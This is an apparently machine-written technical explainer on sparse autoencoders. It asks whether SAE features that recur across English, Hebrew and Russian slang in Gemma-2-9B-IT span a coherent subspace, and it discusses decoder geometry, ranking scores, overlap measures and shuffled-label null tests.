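# Do features that recur across inputs form a coherent subspace? Testing the claim with decoder vectors

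## Features, decoder vectors and what "shared subspace" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Each vector belongs to a *feature*, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal boilerplate or a day of the week. SAEs are among the main tools of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how.

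Researchers often use SAE features to ask whether a model treats a concept the same way in different settings. They collect several kinds of input that involve the concept, such as text in several languages, rank the features by how strongly they respond to it in each kind, and look for features near the top of every list. Finding such features is not enough to show that the model has a "shared subspace" for the concept. A subspace depends on where vectors point, which an SAE stores separately from the information about when features fire that the lists are based on.

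### Activations, encoders and decoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *activation vector*. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers, the list has 3,584 entries, so each activation is an arrow in a 3,584-dimensional space. The individual entries rarely mean much by themselves. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) collects several lines of evidence which suggest that a good part of an activation is a sparse sum of meaningful vectors, but nobody knows in advance which vectors those are.

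An SAE learns candidates. Its encoder turns an activation x into one non-negative number per feature:

h(x) = σ(Wx + c)

Its decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ + b

The matrix W has one row per feature, c and b are fixed offsets, and σ sets anything negative or too small to zero. Feature i "fires" on an input x when hᵢ(x) is above zero, and hᵢ(x) is its firing strength. The vector dᵢ is the feature's *decoder vector*, the direction it adds to the sum when it fires. All the decoder vectors of one SAE form its *dictionary*. Training brings x̂ closer to x and penalizes firing, so that only a small fraction of the m terms are nonzero on any one token.

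In Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind, each feature has its own learned threshold. The firing strength is zero below the threshold, and above it the value passes through unchanged. Training penalizes the number of features that fire. It also rescales each decoder vector to length one after every step, so dᵢ gives only a direction and hᵢ(x) contains all the information about magnitude.

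Lieberum and colleagues call the learned unit in an SAE a "latent" and reserve "feature" for a concept the language model itself may represent. The distinction is sensible because a learned unit need not match any such concept. Much of the literature still calls the learned unit a "feature", and the word has that meaning from here on. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines the unit as a pair (hⱼ, dⱼ), where hⱼ is a firing function and dⱼ is a direction, and this is the right way to think of a feature.

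A feature's encoder parameters (its row in W, its offset and its threshold) determine when it fires, while its decoder vector determines what it adds. In Gemma Scope, W starts training as the transpose of the decoder matrix, but nothing ties the two together after that. It is also possible to change the firing strengths without changing the directions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* with several dictionaries, including a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it. They held the decoder fixed and recomputed the coefficients by least squares, using only features that the encoder had already switched on and accepting only solutions that rebuilt the activation at least as well as the original coefficients. The same activation and dictionary can therefore go with more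 than one set of firing strengths. A decoder vector stays the same however often its feature fires.

### Cosine, span and subspace

The *cosine* of two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. For vectors of length one it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Take three such vectors in ordinary three-dimensional space:

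u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), w = (0, 1, 0)

The cosine between u and v is 0.8, between v and w it is 0.6, and between u and w it is 0. The average of these, the *mean pairwise cosine*, is about 0.47.

The *span* of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling them and adding the results. All three vectors above have 0 as their last entry, so their combinations stay on the floor of the room, and together they cover all of it. The floor is a *subspace* because scaling or adding vectors in it always gives another vector in it. Its *dimension* is the smallest number of vectors needed to span it. Here that is two, because u and w span the floor on their own and v = 0.8u + 0.6w is already in their span.

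Now take (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), each of which has length √18. Every pair has a cosine of 9/18, or 0.5. On average these vectors lie slightly closer together than u, v and w, yet they span all three dimensions. A set of vectors can therefore be closer together than another set and still span more dimensions.

The word "rank" has two meanings here. In linear algebra, the rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space that its columns span. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the word this way for a "rank-r" subspace with r = 8. In work that sorts features, a feature's rank is its place in the sorted list, and two lists "overlap by rank" when the same features are near the top of both. From here on, this report uses "rank" for a place in a list and "dimension" for the linear algebra meaning, except in the fixed term "effective rank", which is a way of counting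 dimensions.

Under these definitions, the claim that shared features form a subspace is trivially true, because any set of vectors spans one. Ten features drawn at random from a dictionary also span a subspace, almost certainly of ten dimensions. Observing that some features recur therefore adds nothing to the claim. Its only content comes from the word "coherent", which usually accompanies it, and researchers can mean at least three things by that word.

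### Three senses of coherence

The vectors may point in similar directions. This is *closeness*. For example, two features for jokes might have decoder vectors 20 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.94. Closeness is easy to compute and carries some information about meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared the cosines of 95,206 pairs of decoder vectors with the similarity of the explanations a language model wrote for the same features. The two measures were positively correlated in 130 of 136 SAEs, with a median rank correlation of about 0.43 (1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order). A high cosine is therefore a hint that two features concern related things, but the correlation is too weak to establish that a particular set of ten features is related.

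*Low dimension* means that the vectors span few dimensions relative to how many there are. The standard example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the SAE features of Mistral 7B, another open model, and used one group to find a plane in which the model's weekday activations form a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) also works inside a fitted weekday subspace, so it disputes the circular shape more than the small number of dimensions. An idealised version of the circle shows why low dimension needs its own test. Seven unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle span only two dimensions, but their mean pairwise cosine is −1/6, so a test of closeness would reject them. Real groups are less extreme, partly because researchers often find them by looking for high cosines.

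*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* faces the same problem when comparing two languages. Matched answers might point in different directions in the two languages even if the answers as a whole occupy the same few dimensions, and a cosine between matched answers would miss that. So the paper estimates an eight-dimensional answer subspace for each language and measures how much the two overlap. It compares the result with random subspaces of the same dimension and with subspaces from independently trained models, because two small subspaces can overlap partly by chance.

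There is also a theoretical reason to expect low-dimensional groups of features. A standard SAE gives each feature a single decoder vector, so a concept that varies along two or more dimensions has to use several features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the usual training objective favours more vectors inside the concept's subspace than are needed to span it. A test of low dimension looks for this pattern of many vectors in few dimensions. The pattern seems less clear in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs break curved structures into many local, partly redundant features and do not capture them as coherent subspaces. If that holds generally, a scattered set of decoder vectors is weak evidence that the model itself lacks a unified representation, because the scatter may come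 from the SAE.

The last sense is *common function*, meaning that the features have the same effect on the model's output, as when each of several features makes casual wording more likely. Suvorikova and colleagues use small constructions to prove that features with close directions need not share a function. The directions (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0) have a cosine of about 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to the second entry, the two features push the output in opposite directions. Features can also share a function without being close. If the later layers respond only to the sum of the first two entries, then u and w from the earlier example have identical effects, even though they are at a right angle. These constructions treat the rest of the model as linear, which is reasonable for small changes at best, and they don't show how often such cases occur in a trained model.

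### The slang study

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026), hereafter the slang study, is a good running example because its argument covers nearly every step from recurring features to a coherent subspace. It examines whether a language model represents slang and informal speech as one abstract concept across languages or as a collection of language-specific memories. The study uses Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, and reads its activations through SAEs with 131,072 features each at layers 9 and 20. Each SAE has about 37 times as many decoder vectors as the space has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Available SAEs limited the choice of layers. The study also examined layer 31 but dropped it because hardly any features there were active enough on the words in question.

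The data consist of 8,621 labelled uses of words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" and "sick" in English. There are 130 target words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. Because the same word appears in both senses, a feature cannot separate slang from literal use just by detecting the word. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that it may still respond to other differences, since the two uses of "sick" differ in topic and mood as well as in register (the level of formality).

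Kialy and colleagues find a small set of features that rank high on the slang lists of all three languages, and they describe these features as a geometrically coherent "informal register subspace". They rightly treat these as separate claims. Overlap alone does not imply a coherent subspace, they write, since the same features could recur across languages without occupying any meaningful region of the space of decoder vectors. They therefore also measure cosines and run a steering experiment, in which they add a vector built from the shared features to the model's activations and check whether the output becomes more or less formal. These tests address how close the vectors are and what they do, so it remains open how far the evidence supports calling the features a "subspace".

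How much this matters depends on what the subspace is for. Lieberum and colleagues list hoped-for uses of SAEs, including explaining unexpected behaviour, detecting hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous systems. Kialy and colleagues raise the more immediate concern that casual phrasing can hide harmful intent from a model's safeguards. For a monitor that only checks whether ten features fire, recurrence is enough, and the geometry of their decoder vectors doesn't matter. Geometry matters more for a monitor that measures how much of an activation lies in the span of those vectors, because every direction unrelated to the concept lets unrelated activity into the measurement.

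Steering with an average is even more sensitive. If ten decoder vectors are all at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them, so the steering vector is only weakly aligned with any of the features that went into it. Explanation is the most demanding use. The claim that a model has a single concept of informality, rather than ten separate detectors that happen to respond to slang, needs evidence about what the features have in common beyond when they fire.

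## Why features that recur together need not point in related directions

A ranked list of features depends only on their firing functions, and the decoder vectors can vary freely while those functions stay fixed. The same few features can therefore rank high for slang in English, Hebrew and Russian without marking out one region of the activation space where the model represents informality. Their decoder vectors need not be similar, even though one would expect that of features that fire on the same kinds of text.

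### What goes into a ranked list

Picture a table with one row per token and one column per feature, where each entry is a firing strength hᵢ(x). Anyone who has this table, and knows which rows are slang and which language each row comes from, can produce the ranked lists without ever opening the decoder. The slang study needs even less. Kialy and colleagues score each feature by

Δᵢ = P(hᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(hᵢ > 0 | literal)

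Δᵢ is the share of slang tokens on which feature i fires minus the share of literal tokens on which it fires, counting only tokens of the target word. The score is computed separately in each of the three languages, and only features that reach the top 100 in all three are kept. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so Δᵢ does not depend on how strongly a feature fires.

Suppose we shuffled the decoder vectors of the layer-20 SAE among its features and left the encoder alone. Every feature would fire on the same tokens as before, so the lists would not change and the same ten features would form the shared core, but their decoder vectors would now be arbitrary. The mean pairwise cosine of ten unit vectors can be anything from −1/9 to 1, and any value in that range is consistent with the lists.

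Features can appear on all three lists without ever firing on the same token. For example, if each language has 100 slang tokens and 100 literal tokens, feature A could fire on slang tokens 1 to 40 and feature B on slang tokens 41 to 80, with neither firing on any literal token. Both would have Δ = 0.4 in every language and could top all three lists. A might respond to slang praise and B to slang insults. This could happen in the slang study, where very selective features tend to fire on only part of the slang. For one layer-20 feature, about 97% of the firings are on slang tokens, but it fires on only 24% of the slang tokens.

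### Exact reconstruction leaves both free

The shuffled SAE is an unfair example in one respect, because it would no longer reconstruct the model's activations. The need to reconstruct them might link a feature's firing pattern to its direction.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it does not. They compare the firing patterns of two features with an activation similarity:

ρ(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²])

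Here E is the average over inputs. The formula is the cosine between two columns of the table of firings. It equals 0 if the features never fire on the same token and 1 if their strengths always stand in the same ratio. Their Proposition 1 states that exact reconstruction is compatible with a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, and also with a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. (How similarly two features affect the output is a further question, whose answer depends on both quantities.)

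The proof consists of two constructions, shown here with small numbers. In the first, every activation is a multiple z of the direction (0.6, 0.8). Features j and k both have that direction as their decoder vector, but j fires only when z is at most 2 and k only when z is above 2. In the second, the decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both features always fire with the same strength z.

| Construction | z | Activation | hⱼ | hₖ | Rebuilt as |
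|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, never together | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 1·(0.6, 0.8) + 0·(0.6, 0.8) |
| One direction, never together | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 0 | 3 | 0·(0.6, 0.8) + 3·(0.6, 0.8) |
| Right angle, always together | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) |
| Right angle, always together | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) |

The split direction looks a little artificial. The proof takes the firing functions as given, and a standard encoder could not actually produce the one for j. An encoder's score changes steadily along a line, so it cannot rise with z up to 2 and then drop to nothing. The problem disappears once the activation also contains some information about context. Let the activation be (z, t), where z lies between 0 and 10 and t is 0 in one context and 1 in another, and let

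hⱼ = max(0, z − 10t)  and  hₖ = max(0, z + 10t − 10)

When t is 0, j fires with strength z and k is off. When t is 1, k fires with strength z and j is off. If both features have the decoder vector (1, 0), and a third feature fires with strength t along (0, 1), the sum of the three features' outputs reconstructs every activation exactly. The encoder rows of j and k are (1, −10) and (1, 10), which have a cosine of −0.98. An ordinary encoder can therefore use nearly opposite directions to detect two features that have the same decoder vector.

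In the same construction, the lists can also miss a direction that recurs. If English slang came with t = 0 and Hebrew slang with t = 1, no feature would recur across the two languages, even though the direction would.

### Cases in trained SAEs

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls it "feature sharding" when an SAE divides one direction among several features that each fire in different contexts. In one example, from an SAE with about 4,000 features for the small open language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.759, an angle of about 41 degrees, yet the two features never fired on the same token in a fresh sample of Wikipedia text.

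A token cannot be both "they" and "he", but a model can plausibly use much of the same information about each, since both are third-person pronouns. The paper's pair comes from a set already screened for close decoder vectors and little shared firing, so it shows that such pairs exist in trained SAEs but not how common they are.

In the paper's wider sample of pairs from five families of SAEs, 21.5% of pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 fired at largely separate positions. This means that the two features fired together at no more than a tenth of the positions where either fired, and at no more than a fifth of the positions where each one fired. The opposite case was rarer. Among comparison pairs with a cosine below 0.3, 2.1% nearly always fired together, with each feature active at 80% or more of the other's positions. About 30% of the close pairs also met that standard, so features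 that fire together do have more similar decoder directions on average.

These percentages give the share of pairs with a given cosine that fire together. Inferring closeness from recurrence requires the share of pairs firing together that are close. The two can differ a lot because a large dictionary contains far more distant pairs than close ones. Even if a much smaller share of the distant pairs fired together, they could still make up most of the pairs that fire together.

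### Unrelated vectors can build a line

The construction with the right angle has a further consequence, and it cuts against anyone who would conclude too much from scattered decoder vectors. The two decoder vectors have nothing in common, but the activations they build are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, which all lie on one line. The same holds for any number of features. If feature i always fires with strength cᵢz for some fixed cᵢ, the sum of their contributions is

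z(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ)

The bracket is a single fixed vector and only z varies, so ten orthogonal decoder vectors can produce activations that vary in one dimension. The proportions needn't be exact. If the second strength in the example varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times the first, every activation stays within about three degrees of the diagonal.

A trained SAE would probably not keep two such features apart if they fired in fixed proportion on all text. If the second strength is always twice the first, a single feature with decoder vector (1, 2)/√5 and strength √5·z gives the same sum with one firing instead of two, and training penalizes firing. Suvorikova and colleagues use this merger in their model of *absorption*, where one SAE represents a general and a specific concept separately and another SAE uses one feature for both wherever they occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence*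 (2026) makes the related point that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two concepts in the model itself when they always occur together.

The proportion might instead be stable only in the data a researcher studies, which seems the more realistic worry. Suppose one feature responds to youthful speakers and another to exaggeration. They often fire separately in ordinary text, so the SAE would probably learn both. In a dataset of slang uses, they might nearly always fire together and in much the same ratio. The activations in that dataset would then lie close to a line, even though the two decoder vectors were unrelated.

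Ten orthogonal decoder vectors give the SAE ten separate directions for reconstructing activations, but activations on slang may vary in ten directions or in only one. Determining which requires the features' firing strengths as well as their decoder vectors, so the slang study's lists are not enough.

### Do features that fire together have to detect related directions?

One could reasonably object that features that fire on the same tokens should have similar decoder vectors. A feature fires when the activation has a large enough component along its encoder row, so if two features fire on the same tokens, the activations there must have large components along both rows. By this argument, the rows should be similar, and so should the decoder vectors, because a feature's decoder vector usually resembles its encoder row.

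The first half of the argument holds in an extreme case. If two features fire with equal strength on inputs that vary in every direction of the activation space, their encoder rows must be identical, because if the rows differed, so would the strengths on some input. With less varied inputs, the rows need not match. For example, the activation (3, 3) has a large component along both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at a right angle. Training also discourages the extreme case. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that an SAE could replace two features that fire identically with one whose decoder vector is their sum, so that one fewer feature fires. The standard objective has no comparable penalty for two features that have the same decoder vector and fire at different times.

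The second half depends on how closely encoder rows and decoder vectors agree. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed the cosine between the two for each feature in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In a comparable collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma values throughout.

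A cosine of 0.8 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Two features with the same encoder direction could therefore have decoder vectors on opposite sides of it, 74 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.28. If the two deviations are unrelated, which is more typical in a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between the decoder vectors is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.55, the decoder vectors would have a cosine of −0.40 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. So identical encoder directions make related decoder vectors likely but not certain in most layers of Gemma 2 9B, and firing on the same tokens is a much weaker condition than having identical encoder directions.

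Liu and Deng's Gemma SAEs also had 16,384 features each, an eighth as many as the slang study's. The cosine between encoder and decoder could well be lower in the larger dictionaries. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that this cosine averaged 0.57 and was lower for features whose decoder vectors had close neighbours. A larger dictionary fits more vectors into the same space, so its features may have closer neighbours.

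An example shows why close neighbours should have this effect. Suppose two features have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. To recover each feature's strength when both are present, each encoder row must cancel the other feature's contribution. The rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) do this. On the activation (1.6, 0.8), which is the sum of the two decoder vectors, both give exactly 1. Each row has a cosine of 0.8 with its own decoder vector, the same as the Gemma average, but the rows have a cosine of −0.6 with each other. The two features therefore fire together and add related directions, although the directions they detect are opposed. The Pythia SAEs contain a milder case. One feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" have a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of only 0.21. These features mostly fire separately, coinciding on seven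 tokens in a sample where they fired 316 and 57 times.

Some SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token, so whether a feature fires depends on the scores of all the others as well as on its own encoder row. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how such an SAE can learn the right decoder vector for a feature that almost never scores in the top k. Gemma Scope uses a threshold per feature instead, so this complication doesn't arise in the slang study.

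### What training does to features that fire together

If anything, the simplest SAEs push features that fire together *apart*. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive this for an SAE in which the encoder rows equal the decoder vectors, all have length one, and there are no offsets. With only two features active, the argument takes a few lines. The firing strengths are zᵢ = dᵢ·x and zⱼ = dⱼ·x. If the decoder makes the best use of these two features, the leftover error x − zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ is at a right angle to both vectors. Multiplying it by dᵢ gives

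dᵢ·x − zᵢ − zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) = 0

The first two terms cancel, so zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) = 0. Feature j is firing, so zⱼ is not zero and the two decoder vectors must be orthogonal. In an SAE of this kind, two features recurring on the same tokens would be evidence *against* their decoder vectors being close.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argued that standard SAEs encourage orthogonality across the whole dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams found that this pressure is more selective. They trained several families of SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. As the constrained SAEs trained, overall overlap between decoder vectors rose, while overlap weighted by how often and how strongly the features fired together fell from its peak. In the finished SAEs, the pairs that fired together most had cosines near zero or slightly below.

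When they relaxed the constraints by allowing offsets, encoder rows of any length, or encoder rows independent of the decoder, some of the pairs that fired together most now had positive cosines. In the SAEs with independent rows, each feature's encoder row stayed nearly orthogonal to the decoder vectors of the features that fired with it, much as in the example with (1, −0.75). Gemma Scope also has independent rows, so the decoder vectors of its co-firing features may well have slightly positive cosines. However, the tests used a much smaller model, and the tendency describes many pairs taken together, so it doesn't determine the angle of any one pair.

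The best evidence for the objection comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compared two SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variance in how similarly the features fired. But each pair takes one feature from each SAE, and neither SAE is penalized for learning a feature that the other has learned, so many close pairs are probably the same feature learned twice. Within one SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages such duplicates. The comparison also includes only pairs with similar decoder vectors, so it leaves out orthogonal features that fire together.

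Co-occurrence can also slightly distort the angles between the vectors an SAE learns. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows in theory that if two concepts are correlated in the data, a sparsity penalty slightly mixes their learned vectors, so the angle between them differs from the angle in the model. The effect vanishes as the penalty shrinks. Together with the tilt that Costa and Tolooshams observed, this means that a slightly positive average cosine among features that fire on the same tokens could come from the way SAEs learn, whatever the features are about. The cosine is evidence about slang only if it is higher than the average for other features that fire together.

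## Ranking the features and testing their overlap against chance

To find recurring features, researchers must choose the inputs, a score for ranking features, the number k of top features to keep for each input, and a measure of overlap between the resulting lists. Each choice affects both how many features recur and how many would recur by chance. A count of shared features therefore means little without an estimate of the count expected by chance.

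### Choosing the inputs

The score needs a contrast between two kinds of input, because most features that fire on slang also fire on all sorts of other text. But a contrast can also pick up the wrong difference. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took features that respond more to written-out reasoning than to other text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. Many supposed reasoning features may therefore be detecting words like "wait" that are common in reasoning.

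The effect was much weaker in Gemma 2 9B, the base version of the slang study's model, where the inserted tokens had a large effect on only 6% to 8% of the features. But none of the 40 remaining features that Ma and colleagues examined there tracked reasoning. Some responded to formal academic style instead.

The slang study guards against word detectors by using the same target words on both sides of the contrast:

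| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang instances | 968 | 1,776 | 538 |
| Literal instances | 1,857 | 2,751 | 721 |
| Target words | 130 | 18 | 15 |
| Share of slang instances from the five commonest words | 22.6% | 78.5% | 58% |

Ten more English instances have no conclusive label, which brings the total to 8,621. The Russian sentences come from VKontakte and Telegram, and the Hebrew ones from forums, lyrics and theatrical texts. Most literal examples come from the same sources as the slang in their language, so differences between sources are unlikely to explain much. GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentences that had no existing label. Kialy and colleagues checked samples of the uses it labelled as slang by hand, and found that 96% of the English labels and 92% of the Hebrew labels were correct. Random errors at this rate would mostly lower the scores.

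### Choosing the score

The slang study's score, Δ, is the difference between how often a feature fires on slang tokens and how often it fires on literal tokens. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of difference to compare collections of documents, counting the documents in which a feature fires. They tested it on collections with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. A language model rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average rating was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone, so the score finds relevant features, at least when the difference is broad.

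Very different features can have almost the same difference in firing frequency, Δ. In the English data at layer 20, feature 88782 fires on 17.3% of slang tokens and 0.3% of literal tokens, while feature 28165 fires on 40.4% and 23.1%, so their Δ values are 17.0 and 17.3 percentage points. One alternative is the frequency ratio that Ma and colleagues compute, with 0.01 added to both frequencies to avoid dividing by zero. It is about 14 for the first feature and 1.7 for the second. Ranking by the ratio instead of Δ favours features that rarely fire on literal tokens over features that fire on a lot of slang.

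Neither score uses the strength of firing. Ma and colleagues' main score does, by comparing mean activations:

d = (mean on one kind of text − mean on the other) / pooled standard deviation

The first ranking used each feature's strongest activation in a text, averaged over texts. The other two used the frequency ratio and the probability that a random reasoning text activates the feature more strongly than a random non-reasoning text. The three top-100 lists overlapped substantially, partly because the features had to pass the same minimum thresholds in all three rankings.

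*Attribution* scores a feature by its estimated effect on the output. The usual approximation multiplies the feature's activation by a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. By the chain rule, the attribution of feature i on input x is

hᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · g)

where g is the gradient of some output quantity, such as the score of the correct answer, with respect to the model's activation vector. This score uses the decoder vector dᵢ, so it is an exception to the rule that a ranked list depends only on when and how strongly features fire. Two features with identical firings can have very different attributions if one points in a direction that the later layers ignore.

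### Choosing the cut-off and the overlap measure

The slang study's cut-off of k = 100 keeps fewer than one feature in a thousand. A larger k lets in weaker associations and more coincidences. If researchers try several cut-offs and report the most impressive overlap, they need to make the same selection in the null comparison, or the result will look more surprising than it is.

The simplest measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists. The *Jaccard index* divides that number by the number of features on at least one of them:

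J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two lists of length k that share m features is m/(2k − m), so it ranks pairs of lists in the same order as the plain count m. It is more useful for sets of unequal size. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies it to languages that take part in different numbers of shared features, and finds that it partly reflects how closely the languages are related.

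Both measures ignore order within the lists. *Rank-biased overlap*, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced, gives more weight to agreement near the top. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write it as

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) · (A₁p + A₂p² + A₃p³ + …)

Here A_d is the fraction of the top d items that the two lists share, and p is between 0 and 1. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. One way to choose p is to set 1/(1 − p) equal to the depth of interest. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) does this with p = 0.9 for lists of ten.

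The slang study's actual top fives at layer 20 show how much the measure can matter:

| Place | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35440 | 115163 | 93521 |
| 2 | 33236 | 35440 | 97003 |
| 3 | 93521 | 74327 | 115163 |
| 4 | 7697 | 93521 | 45410 |
| 5 | 108864 | 97003 | 35440 |

Features 35440 and 93521 are on all three lists. English and Hebrew share only these two, so A₁ to A₅ are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. With p = 0.8, the first five terms of the formula add up to 0.21. The other pairs work out as follows:

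| Pair | Shared features | Jaccard index | RBO, first five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Hebrew | 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| English and Russian | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hebrew and Russian | 4 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Hebrew and Russian share twice as many features as English and Hebrew do, but their rank-biased overlap is lower because their lists share no features in the top two places. If the order near the top is mostly noise, the number of shared features is the better measure. It also extends easily to three lists, while rank-biased overlap compares two at a time.

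Ties need care under any of these measures. Many features can have the same Δ, especially in a small dataset, and software may order them by feature number. Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by an item's identifier inflates rank-biased overlap, because tied items then come in the same order on both lists. A plain count has the same problem if ties fall at the cut-off.

With k = 100, Kialy and colleagues found these overlaps:

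| | On all three lists | On exactly two | On one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 | 9 | 32 | 209 |
| Layer 20 | 10 | 30 | 210 |

The lists contain 250 different features at each layer, of which the shared core makes up about 4%.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose each language's list were a random draw of 100 features from the 131,072 in the dictionary. A given feature on the English list would be on the Hebrew list with probability 100/131,072, and on the Russian list with the same probability. The expected number on all three is

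100 × (100/131,072)² ≈ 0.00006

Some features are much more likely than others to reach the top 100. This figure assumes that all are equally likely, so even a single shared feature would look extraordinary against it.

Kialy and colleagues instead shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language, recomputed every Δ, made new top-100 lists and counted the features that appeared on all three lists. Over 10,000 repetitions, the mean count was 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.90 and a maximum of 7. Shuffled labels produce about 13,000 times as much overlap as random lists do.

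Most of this gap comes from differences in how often features fire. With shuffled labels, a feature's Δ averages zero, but its standard deviation is about

√( f(1 − f)(1/n + 1/m) )

where f is the share of all target tokens on which the feature fires, n is the number of slang tokens and m the number of literal tokens. Take the Russian data and count one token per instance, so that n = 538 and m = 721. A feature that fires on half the tokens has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and it exceeds 3 points in about one shuffle in seven. A feature that fires on 1% of the tokens fires about 13 times in all. Even if every one of those firings landed on a token labelled slang, its Δ would be only 13/538, or 2.4 points.

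Features that never fire on the target words always have a Δ of zero, so the shuffled lists draw on the small minority that fire often on these words. Many of those fire often in all three languages, so the same features repeatedly rank at the top across languages. We would expect a mean of 0.74 if each list were 100 features drawn at random from about 1,160, since 100³/1,160² ≈ 0.74.

The shuffle is a better null comparison because it preserves each feature's firing frequency and any tendency of features to fire together, and breaks only their link with the labels. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why preserving firing frequency matters in a different kind of comparison. It calls a feature "novel" if its firings have a Jaccard index below 0.1 with those of every feature in a reference SAE. In one setting, 85% of features counted as novel, but so did 97% of random firing patterns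 of the same size. Rare features overlap little with anything, and only a comparison that preserves firing frequency can show this.

The slang study's shuffles never produced more than 7 shared features, compared with the observed counts of 9 and 10, so luck with the labels is a poor explanation for the core. However, Kialy and colleagues report a single null distribution for both layers, even though 892 features fire on at least 5% of the pooled slang tokens at layer 9 and only 169 do at layer 20. With fewer frequent features to draw from, the shuffled lists could well overlap more at layer 20. The count of 10 is only 3 above the shuffled maximum, so each layer should have its own null distribution.

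The shuffle also removes the link with slang from all three languages at once, so it can't be used to estimate how many features would appear on all three lists if each language had real slang features of its own that coincided only by accident. One could estimate that number by keeping the real scores and swapping them at random, within each language, among features that fire about equally often. This second null would be useful because real but unrelated associations might also concentrate among frequent features.

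### What can still mislead

**Dense features.** *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a feature *dense* if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, some track its part of speech, and others help regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. They don't seem to be accidents of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that the dense features span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the span of equally many non-dense features did not have this effect.

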